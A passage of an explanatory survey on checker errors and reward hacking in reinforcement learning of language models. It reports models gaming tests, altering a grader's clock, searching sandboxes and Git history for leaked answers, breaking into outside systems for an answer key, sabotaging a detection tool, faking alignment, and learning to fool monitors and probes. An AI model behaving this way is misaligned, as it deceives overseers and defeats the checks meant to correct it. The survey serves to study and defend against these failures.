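Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. In Xin's audit of equivalent rewrites, two of the four checkers were the same library with different settings. One setting accepted 79.9% of the rewrites and the other 53.8%, and the two disagreed on about half. Another checker never rejected a rewrite but returned no verdict on 12.7% of them, which in training would normally mean no reward.

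Gupta and Joshi collected checkers' error rates on answers written by models. In one audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, 38.5% were right. Another study found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers such checkers accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of the right answers. Language models acting as judges tend instead to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

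The answer key can also be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model has to turn into database queries. They corrected 372 of the examples, or 62%.

### The effect of random errors

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong attempt with probability α and rejects a right one with probability β, and nothing else about the attempt affects the verdict. A right attempt then earns 1 − β on average, and a wrong one earns α. The gap between them is:

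*J* = 1 − α − β

If a share *p* of the attempts is correct, the average reward is α + *Jp*. Subtracting this average, as GRPO does, leaves correct attempts with *J*(1 − *p*) on average and wrong ones with −*Jp*. A perfect checker would give them 1 − *p* and −*p*, so the errors multiply the learning signal by *J*.

A checker's *J* is the share of right attempts it accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones has a *J* of 0.7. A checker that decides by coin toss has a *J* of 0, so training on its results doesn't favor right attempts over wrong ones. If a checker accepts a larger share of wrong attempts than of right ones, *J* is negative and training makes the model worse.

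Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of learning but not its direction, which depends only on whether *J* is above or below zero. They conclude that random errors affect how fast training proceeds but not its eventual outcome, and estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

Their equations imply that checker errors slow training more in its later stages. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong attempts eventually becomes inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, so cutting that share to a tenth requires about tripling the number of steps. If the checker rejects even a few right answers at random, the same cut requires multiplying the number of steps by ten.

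Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training a model with 3 billion parameters on Python tasks and flipping some of the verdicts. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. But training stopped after two passes through the data, so slower learning also meant a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with accurate verdicts. At a *J* of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

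### When right answers are rare

Even with a high *J*, most of the rewards can go to wrong attempts. Suppose that 1 attempt in 100 is right, and that the checker accepts 2% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones, for a *J* of 0.88. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and 90 of those pass. The other 9,900 are wrong and 198 of those pass. So 198 of the 288 rewarded attempts, or 69%, are wrong. With the same checker, the share depends heavily on how hard the task is:

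| Attempts that are right | Rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 96% |

Training can still work despite these errors if they are random. The 198 wrong attempts are then a random sample of all wrong attempts, so any particular mistake is rewarded only 2% of the time, while a right answer is rewarded 90% of the time. But if the 198 share a feature, such as a phrase, training will reinforce that feature.

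### Experiments with random errors

Some models learn well despite many random errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on a share of the training questions. When 40% of the questions were rewarded this way, *J* was only 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. At 50%, where *J* is 0, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although *J* was 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

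Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They reversed the test results for whole groups of attempts, choosing new groups at random each time the model attempted a task. With 20% of groups reversed, Qwen3 8B finished within one point of a model trained on accurate results, and with 30% it finished about two points behind. They evaluated on only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

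Reversing every result in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the other 80% still push the right way, so the net push is 60% of what it would have been. Errors on individual attempts seem to do more harm. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of attempts separately, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed every result in 10% of groups and 0.900 with no errors. Only two runs had separate errors, but the gap has a plausible explanation. When all eight attempts at a task are wrong, reversing the whole group gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. If just one is wrongly marked correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, as a lone correct attempt would.

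### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real checkers tend to make the same mistake whenever an attempt has a certain feature. To compare these systematic errors with random ones, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added errors to an accurate checker, and kept the accurate version to measure how many answers were really right:

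| Errors added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

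Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right, so the "python" checker left them far worse than they started.

The two words had different effects because the models wrote different things with them. "Certainly" came before ordinary working, which was often right. Once nearly every attempt contained the word, nearly every attempt passed, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. With "python," the models wrote something that looked like code and then made up its output. In the example above, the answer is 79.637, but the model reported −33.054.

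Egashira and colleagues then tried three-word phrases as triggers. Before training, they measured how often OLMo used each phrase and how attempts with the phrase scored under the accurate checker, relative to other attempts at the same question:

| Phrase that earns the reward | Attempts using it before training | Average true advantage | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
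| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompany right answers spread and then stop the learning early. A phrase that accompanies wrong answers causes a collapse if it is common enough at the start, and otherwise disappears. In the last row, the model learned to repeat its instructions, which contain the phrase, instead of answering.

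The average error rate would not have predicted this. The checker that rewarded "reason step by" began with a false-positive rate of roughly 13% and no false negatives, so *J* was about 0.87. The formula predicts only slightly slower learning because it assumes that the error rates stay fixed, but the false-positive rate rose as the model used the phrase more. The average error rate was also a poor guide when the researchers restricted the accepted wrong answers to one side of the true value. Fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the final models were worse, probably because the errors now trained them to answer consistently too high or too low.

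Systematic false negatives did much less damage, because a model can learn to avoid them. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so almost no correct answers passed at first. Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

These errors were artificial, and the checker passed every attempt that contained the trigger, "python". When the trigger worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with no errors. A model that had already been through instruction training was unharmed because it never wrote "python" during training.

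### Training on weak tests

Tests for coding tasks also make systematic errors, because a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Rajan found many such suites but did not show whether training on them makes a model worse at programming. Zhang (2026) tested this in July 2026 in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, after registering the design and the criteria for success.

Zhang trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder on 250 MBPP tasks with GRPO, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a stronger set of about 105 per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with everything else the same. Zhang then scored both versions with strong tests on 292 new tasks.

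The models trained on weak tests received 8.4 percentage points more reward, but did only 0.2 points worse on the new tasks. The 90% interval for that difference runs from 0.4 points better to 0.7 points worse, well inside the 1.5-point limit that Zhang set beforehand. Two other model families, with 1 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, also stayed within the limit.

The weak tests rewarded bad code. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests, Zhang judged that 47.6% had real bugs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the stronger tests or inputs that the task did not allow. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang found more of these cases.

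The errors probably did little harm because no single habit could exploit them. A word like "Certainly" earned a reward on every question, but each weak test suite accepts different mistakes. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 buggy programs were all different. The share of rewards going to wrong programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model was already making the same kinds of mistakes. Correct and buggy programs in the same group earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the buggy ones. However, in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive.

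The result covers only small models and short training. A larger model might learn a general way to find what a suite fails to test, and a longer run would give it more chances to do so. Even the better-trained models improved by less than 3 points on the new tasks, so there was little improvement for the errors to reduce. On the new MBPP tasks whose own tests were weak, the models trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse, though Zhang did not plan that comparison and five tasks account for most of the gap.

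### Why the studies seem to disagree

The title of one 2026 paper calls an imperfect verifier "good enough" and the title of another calls noisy data "destructive," but the two papers tested different errors. Plesner and colleagues chose new errors at random each time, so the errors tended to cancel out. Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys, which reward the same wrong answer every time. The keys also came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Zhu and Kang then trained, so the keys rewarded mistakes the model was already likely to make.

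An earlier study found that training a model on wrong answer keys worked almost as well as training it on correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, training on the wrong keys gave a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on correct keys, about the same score as when the model was rewarded just for putting any answer in a box.

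The formula gives a negative *J* for each of these questions, because the checker never passes the right answer and sometimes passes a wrong one. The trained model still did better than its untrained version with one try per problem, perhaps because it had learned the answer format, but it did worse with several tries.

At moderate error levels, the two sides' results are closer than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's models lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when half the answer keys were wrong, and Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points with 40% of questions reversed. Accidental human errors also lowered accuracy. Training on the corrected BIRD examples gave 5% to 12% higher accuracy than training on the originals.

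Results also depend on the model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks they are already good at. Qwen2.5-7B still did reasonably well on mathematics after training with unreliable rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B did not, and both did poorly on hard logic puzzles. This may explain why Llama collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment. MATH-500 scores may also overstate the Qwen models' ability. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the problems were in the Qwen model's training data.

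Random errors can do much more harm under some training setups. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a fixed training budget, no clipping, and a penalty for moving away from the original model, in which random flips lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. With that penalty, the model settles at a point that depends on *J*, so longer training may not recover the lost points.

### Correcting for known error rates

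If a developer knows α and β, the reward itself can be corrected. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose replacing the checker's reward *r̃* with:

*r̂* = (*r̃* − α) / (1 − α − β)

If a checker's error rates are known, training can correct for them by subtracting the false positive rate from the raw reward (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and dividing the result by *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. With 2% false positives and 10% false negatives, the reward is 1.114 for a pass and −0.023 for a failure. Right attempts then get an average reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, as with a perfect checker. But when *J* is small, each verdict produces a very large positive or negative reward, and training may become unstable.

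This correction has no effect in standard GRPO because it shifts and scales every reward in the same way, and the advantage formula cancels both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards directly as the advantages.

Their second method needs only β. It weights each pass by β and each failure by β − 1, which are +0.1 and −0.9 in the example. The average weight is then 0 for right attempts and −0.88, or −*J*, for wrong ones. The model learns by moving away from wrong attempts, and the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker. To estimate β during training, the researchers send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model, which looks for right ones.

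Gupta and Joshi report that this second method raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when they added false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With a real checker's errors, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang found that the method did not help when half the answer keys were wrong, even though they gave it the true error rates. The method assumes that every right answer is equally likely to be rejected, but a wrong key rejects all right answers to its question and a correct key rejects none. Nobody has tested either method on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

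Fixing the checker avoids these assumptions. The TinyV system rechecks only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. It improved scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. For code, Zhang found a way to locate weak tests before training that takes little compute: sample 16 programs per task from the untrained model and count how many pass the original tests but fail stronger ones. These counts predicted where false positives would appear in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

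A developer may not notice false positives without an outside check. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is not, in general, enough to detect them. A rising reward can mean that the model is solving more problems or that it is getting more wrong answers accepted. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) distinguished the two by scoring every attempt with an exact checker while training a 4-billion-parameter model on weaker ones. Training on one checker that accepted too much led to a lower true reward than training on the exact checker in every repeated run, though the difference was not always significant.

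Accurately checking only some of the attempts can be enough to offset a faulty reward. Moya and colleagues used partial audits to make accepted errors less likely and right answers more likely, but the correction has to be stronger than the faulty reward's effect. Egashira and colleagues used their accurate checker on only some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten brought the "Certainly" models close to normal performance. The "python" models still collapsed at that rate, and preventing this took an accurate check on every second step.

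## Models that exploit the check

A coding model can pass a test by solving the task or by editing the test. The third premise of the ground-truth argument is that the model can affect the verdict only by producing work with the checked property, which excludes editing the test. Training can gradually make this premise false, as when models trained with a faulty checker learned to write "Certainly." Capable models also look for ways to exploit the check while working on a task.

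### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward with a proxy, the reward that training uses in its place. Let *J* be the average total reward that a policy earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which:

*J*(proxy, π′) > *J*(proxy, π) and *J*(true, π′) < *J*(true, π)

A model that changed from π to π′ would earn more while doing worse.

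In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no fixed plan can earn more while cleaning fewer rooms.

That second proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom on 60% of days, and nothing on the others, averages 1.2 on both, so it gets a higher proxy reward than the first robot despite a lower true reward.

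Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a model can vary its action probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or ranks them all equal. They also proved that a finite list of policies always allows other unhackable proxies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the conditions for this second result. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that ranks one above the other must either agree with the true reward or contradict it.

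A language model chooses its tokens at random, so almost any test suite that accepts some wrong programs is hackable in this sense, though a model won't necessarily hack it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, such as a robot solving climate change when it was trained to wash dishes. Training is unlikely to find such policies.

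*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward for a starting policy, and it is hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. Judging by the end of training, the arithmetic models that learned to write "python" meet this definition because they got worse, but the "Certainly" models do not because they still improved.

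### Errors, luck and unclear instructions

Both definitions apply to a reward and a set of policies, but a developer also needs to judge single attempts. A workable rule is that an attempt hacks the reward if it passes by exploiting how the check works instead of doing the task. Suppose the task is to write a function that says whether a number is prime, and the tests try 2, 7, 9 and 10:

| Program | Result | Kind of pass |
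|---|---|---|
| Tries every possible divisor | Passes | Earned |
| Tries only 2 and 3 as divisors | Passes, but is wrong about 25 | Honest error |
| Answers yes or no at random | Passes one time in 16 | Luck |
| Says yes to 2 and 7, and no to every other number | Passes | Hack |

GRPO rewards all four passes equally. The developer can tell the hack from the honest error by changing the tested numbers. The program with two divisors would still pass most new tests, while the last program would fail on any other prime.

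A badly stated task causes a different problem, because a correct program can fail the tests. If a test wrongly counts 9 as prime, the model has to violate the task description to pass. Whether that is cheating depends on what the user asked for and whether the model reports the conflict.

Several other cases are harder to classify. A model may have memorized a published fix during training, as GPT-5.2 apparently did on SWE-bench Verified. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counts this as honest work because the model had already learned the fix when the task began. The third premise still fails, as it does when a forecasting model has memorized the outcome.

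Guessing is another borderline case. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) treats a right answer to a science problem as hacked if the model guessed the formula or the answer instead of deriving it. By this definition, 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's right answers on hard problems were hacked, compared with 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1. Whether these are false positives again depends on whether the designer wants answers or derivations.

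Looking up an answer can be legitimate too. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, point out that a user who needs a proof may be happy with a published one, while an interviewer expects the candidate's own work. In a chess task they borrowed from another study, the prompt asked models to beat the best chess algorithms. When they instead asked models to show their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Some of the original "cheating" may have come from models interpreting the prompt as allowing a chess engine.

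### Common forms of hacking

Code written to pass known tests can be much subtler than a list of answers. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a GPT-5 program that returned an object designed to count as equal to any string, so it matched whatever the test expected. A program by Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted how many times the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time. In the SWE-smith training data, Rajan found an attempt that recognized the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table.

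Models can also exploit the checks on logic puzzles. Gupta and Joshi describe tasks in which the model should find a general rule, but the checker tests only how the rule labels the examples. Trained models listed the labels instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of hard tasks.

A model can also interfere with the test program. It might edit or delete tests, replace the function that runs them, or end the program early with a code that signals success. OpenAI's o3 altered the clock that a scoring program used, according to a METR report that Zhong and colleagues cite. Exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel is the same kind of interference. Deceptive selling is different because the sales record remains accurate.

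When the grader is a model or a person, an agent may try to influence it directly. According to Phan and colleagues, agents in one Anthropic training run began writing to reviewers who appeared nowhere in their instructions, and the company reversed the run. The agents had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty.

### Searching for leaked answers

Another form of hacking is to find the answer in the environment. To build a task from a past bug fix, a developer usually copies the whole project and resets it to the version before the fix. But resetting the visible files doesn't delete the later versions from the database of Git, the program that stores the project's history. An agent that knows Git well can recover the official fix from there.

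In November 2026, Gui tested whether models would look for leaked answers when there were none. Gui ran eight models three times on each of 20 tasks from three large projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM), with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline. The sandbox had no network access and no later versions in its Git database, and the agents could read files but not change them.

Gui sorted the attempts into three levels of severity. An agent at the lowest level looks for later versions through ordinary Git commands or tries to download them. An agent at the middle level searches Git's internal storage for versions that no normal command would show. An agent at the highest level leaves the project and searches the rest of the computer for newer source code or hidden tests, or probes the limits of the sandbox. Gui did not count viewing the whole project history with a standard command.

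Nearly every model made such attempts. The counts for the FFmpeg and LLVM tasks exclude one build problem, where searching installed packages is normal work. In 35 of the remaining 72 combinations of model and task, at least one of the three runs contained an attempt. Two MiniMax models made attempts on eight of the nine tasks, and Kimi K2.7 made none. The baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, searched only on the excluded build problem.

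Agents usually started honestly and began searching when they got stuck. No model searched on the two trivial tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file type. In a Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the original copy. It searched Git's storage, tried the network and looked through the system for another copy of the source code before settling on its own plan.

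Gui attributes this habit to training in environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but the study trained no models, so it can't confirm the cause. Some of the behavior it counts, such as listing installed libraries, could be ordinary exploration.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Researchers usually measure cheating by reading and judging the attempts. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by making tasks that no honest program can pass. They took contest problems from LiveCodeBench and software issues from SWE-bench Verified, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong, and in the other, two tests have different expected results for the same input. For the software issues, they confirmed that the original fix fails the altered tests.

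The instructions tell the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflict. They always conflict in these tasks, so any pass breaks the instructions and the cheating rate is the pass rate. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks whose tests had one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems whose tests had one wrong answer.

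Prompt wording had a large effect on cheating. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strict one. Letting models hand the task to a person also reduced cheating. On software tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

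Testing models on obviously impossible tasks may overstate their dishonesty, because a model can conclude that the task is broken and try to repair it. A model that corrects a wrong test and says so has disobeyed an instruction, but it has not deceived anyone. *CheatBench*, from September 2026, therefore uses tasks that look possible. Each task makes clear that the user expects independent work, but includes a clue to a shortcut, such as a log that names the folder with another candidate's answer. Opening that answer counts as cheating, but noticing the clue does not.

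Phan and colleagues tested nine current agents in ten categories of task. The table shows six of them:

| Agent | Average of ten categories | Mathematical research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 15% |

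In mathematical research, a model can cheat by opening an archive with a claimed proof, and in software engineering by seeking out the existing fix. GPT-6 Sol almost always opened the archive but never sought out the fix. Developers may have trained their models against the well-known coding cheats without changing their general tendency to cheat. A low score also shows only that a model did not take these particular shortcuts.

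In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its ability. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the work, and then opened the file in its next command. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially but did not end it. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher when reminded to submit its own work. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less.

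These rates come from tests with deliberately placed opportunities to cheat, so they don't measure how often models cheat on everyday tasks. On ordinary benchmarks, the rate varies widely. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts 29 unearned passes in 104 results for GPT-5.1 Codex on the original SWE-bench Pro, but only 4 in 96 for GPT-6 Astra. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) found cheating in 78 of 210 passes on a set of 23 hacking exercises. On average, models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% honestly.

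### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Training that rewards cheating could also change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat and trained it on Anthropic production coding environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending the program with a success code before the tests could fail.

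It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned with its developers. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

When the model was told during training that the shortcut was acceptable, it still cheated on more than 99% of attempts, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't teach a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. Because the method doesn't stop the cheating, the developer still ends up with a model that hasn't learned the task.

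Permission may also work less well in other forms. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) cite a study in which training documents that presented hacking as acceptable did not prevent the spread once a model had learned to hack. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misconduct until something in the context triggers it, so a model that passes the usual evaluations might still misbehave in other settings.

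The spread varies between experiments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up Anthropic's study using training outside a company's production systems. As their title, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, indicates, they found some misalignment of this kind.

Khursheed and colleagues asked in November 2026 whether a model with a trained character would resist learning to cheat. They wrote constitutions with five rules, including one never to game an evaluation, and trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow them. The training used documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked each answer against the constitution. They then trained both this model and an untouched copy of the original on coding environments that rewarded hacking.

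The untouched model's cheating rate on the impossible contest problems rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat on coding tasks. Devoting a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution did not reduce this cheating, perhaps because those questions were single exchanges and the cheating happened in long coding tasks. The character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the untouched one on text tasks unlike the coding environments, such as writing a thank-you note scored by how often it used grateful phrases.

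Character training also had a drawback. On the impossible software tasks, monitoring models caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where hacks are harder to spot. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems and rewarded models for answering them. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon." The untouched model argued this in 34% of its harmful answers.

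Severe misconduct outside the trained tasks stayed near zero in all of these models, unlike in Anthropic's study. The two experiments differ in the model, its earlier training and the environments, so they don't show which difference explains the results. Khursheed and colleagues tested one fairly small model, and every coding environment they used was hackable. Together, the studies show that cheating can spread to serious misconduct but doesn't always.

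### Isolating the checker

The most direct countermeasure is to hide the tests and answers from the model. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the impossible software tasks fell almost to zero. But the models did worse on ordinary tasks because they could no longer run the tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance. This stopped the Claude models from editing tests, their most common method of cheating, but models could still write code tailored to the tests.

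Blocking internet access seems to matter as much. *ProgramBench* (2026) requires models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When models had internet access and were told not to cheat, judges flagged cheating in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, mostly for looking up the source code. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, blocks the network except for searches of a saved copy of the web. Giving deliberate cheats a score of zero changed only 8 of its 2,912 results. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and models differ and the 8 changed results don't include cheats that failed anyway.

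Isolation takes careful engineering, and a saved copy of the web is less useful than the live one. Isolation also does not remove the tendency to cheat; Gui's models searched an empty sandbox. A capable model may break out of its sandbox. In 2026, agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answer key for a cybersecurity benchmark.

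### Varying the tests

Testing each attempt on enough new inputs makes a memorized list of answers useless. For example, a primality checker that returns true only for 2 and 7 is wrong on 166 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, because it misses every other prime. If each test uses a random number from that range, the program would still pass four tests 48% of the time, but it would pass 50 tests only about once in 9,000 tries.

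Testing on varied inputs requires a trusted solution to supply the expected outputs. Such a solution is easy to provide for short exercises, but a large project may have only a few handwritten tests, and Rajan found that most model-written tests for such projects rejected the correct fix. Varying the inputs also doesn't stop a model that can read the trusted solution or replace the test program.

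### Searching for exploits before training

Developers can also attack their own environments before training and fix the flaws this exposes. Rajan cites a study that did this repeatedly with tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises. The repairs lowered the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Searching for exploitable tests is cheap. Rajan's checks on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost $14.36 in model fees. Repairing the tests takes far more work and can still leave some exploitable, as with SWE-bench Pro.

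A single search also misses some exploitable tests. In three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them on 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks. When Rajan combined the runs, they covered 35 tasks. A model in training makes far more attempts than any of these searches, and may get better at finding exploits as it learns. The approach works best against loopholes that many attempts would otherwise discover.

### Monitors during training

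A developer can also have another model watch the attempts and penalize any that look like hacks. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In their coding environment, the model could replace the function that ran its tests. They repeated each experiment ten times, each time with the training data in a different order.

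The model learned to hack in every run without a monitor and in most runs with a simple one. When a monitor read its answers, the model also learned to make its hacks look legitimate. It added an explanation after the code in 29% of hacks, up from 5% without a monitor, and messages showing labeled test results rose from 5% to 21%. These tricks also worked on three other judges not used in training, so adding a second judge may protect less than it seems to.

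Another kind of monitor, called a probe, reads the network's internal activity instead of its answers. With this monitor, the model first found hacks that the probe missed, then changed its internal activity so that the probe no longer detected its hacks.

Wong and colleagues built an artificial monitor that had access to the correct verdicts but gave wrong ones at random. Even at 70% accuracy, it did at least as well as realistic monitors that were more accurate before training. As with checkers, random errors do less harm than errors a model can learn to trigger, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work once a model is trained against it.

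The tricks worked less well on stronger judges. Larger penalties suppressed more hacking, but they also increased the training pressure to fool the probe. In some runs with heavy penalties, the model gave only wrong answers while it was learning to fool the probe. Discarding suspicious attempts instead of penalizing them kept the model from changing its internal activity, though some hacking continued.

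Easier tasks made hacking less common even without a monitor. When the model could solve about half the problems at the start of training, 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack, compared with all unmonitored runs when it could solve 20%. Honest solutions to easier tasks earn rewards more often, so hacking has less of an advantage. Models trained on easier tasks get less practice on hard problems, but they did not do worse on the test set.

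Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in two other environments. In a medical chat, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, an improved judge reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, which was still above zero, with no loss of performance. In a biography task, where the hack was to invent details, a better judge suppressed the hacking, but an improved probe barely reduced it. They conclude that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance.

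Their models did not write out any reasoning before answering. A monitor that can read a model's reasoning often catches more, but penalizing the model for what the monitor finds there can teach the model to hide its intentions.

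## Rewarding results or rewarding steps

An answer key scores only the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward with a method that makes no sense. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 16/63 into 1/3.

Outcome-based training rewards only the result, while process-based training rewards each sensible step, whether or not it leads to a good result. Process-based training would not reward the crossing-out even when the answer is right.

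### The safety argument

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the organization behind the research assistant Elicit, argue in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that process-based systems are safer than outcome-based ones. The steps they describe are larger than a line of arithmetic. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for papers, keep only the randomized trials with a low risk of bias, and summarize them. People give demonstrations or feedback for each step and don't train the system on whether the user's health improved.

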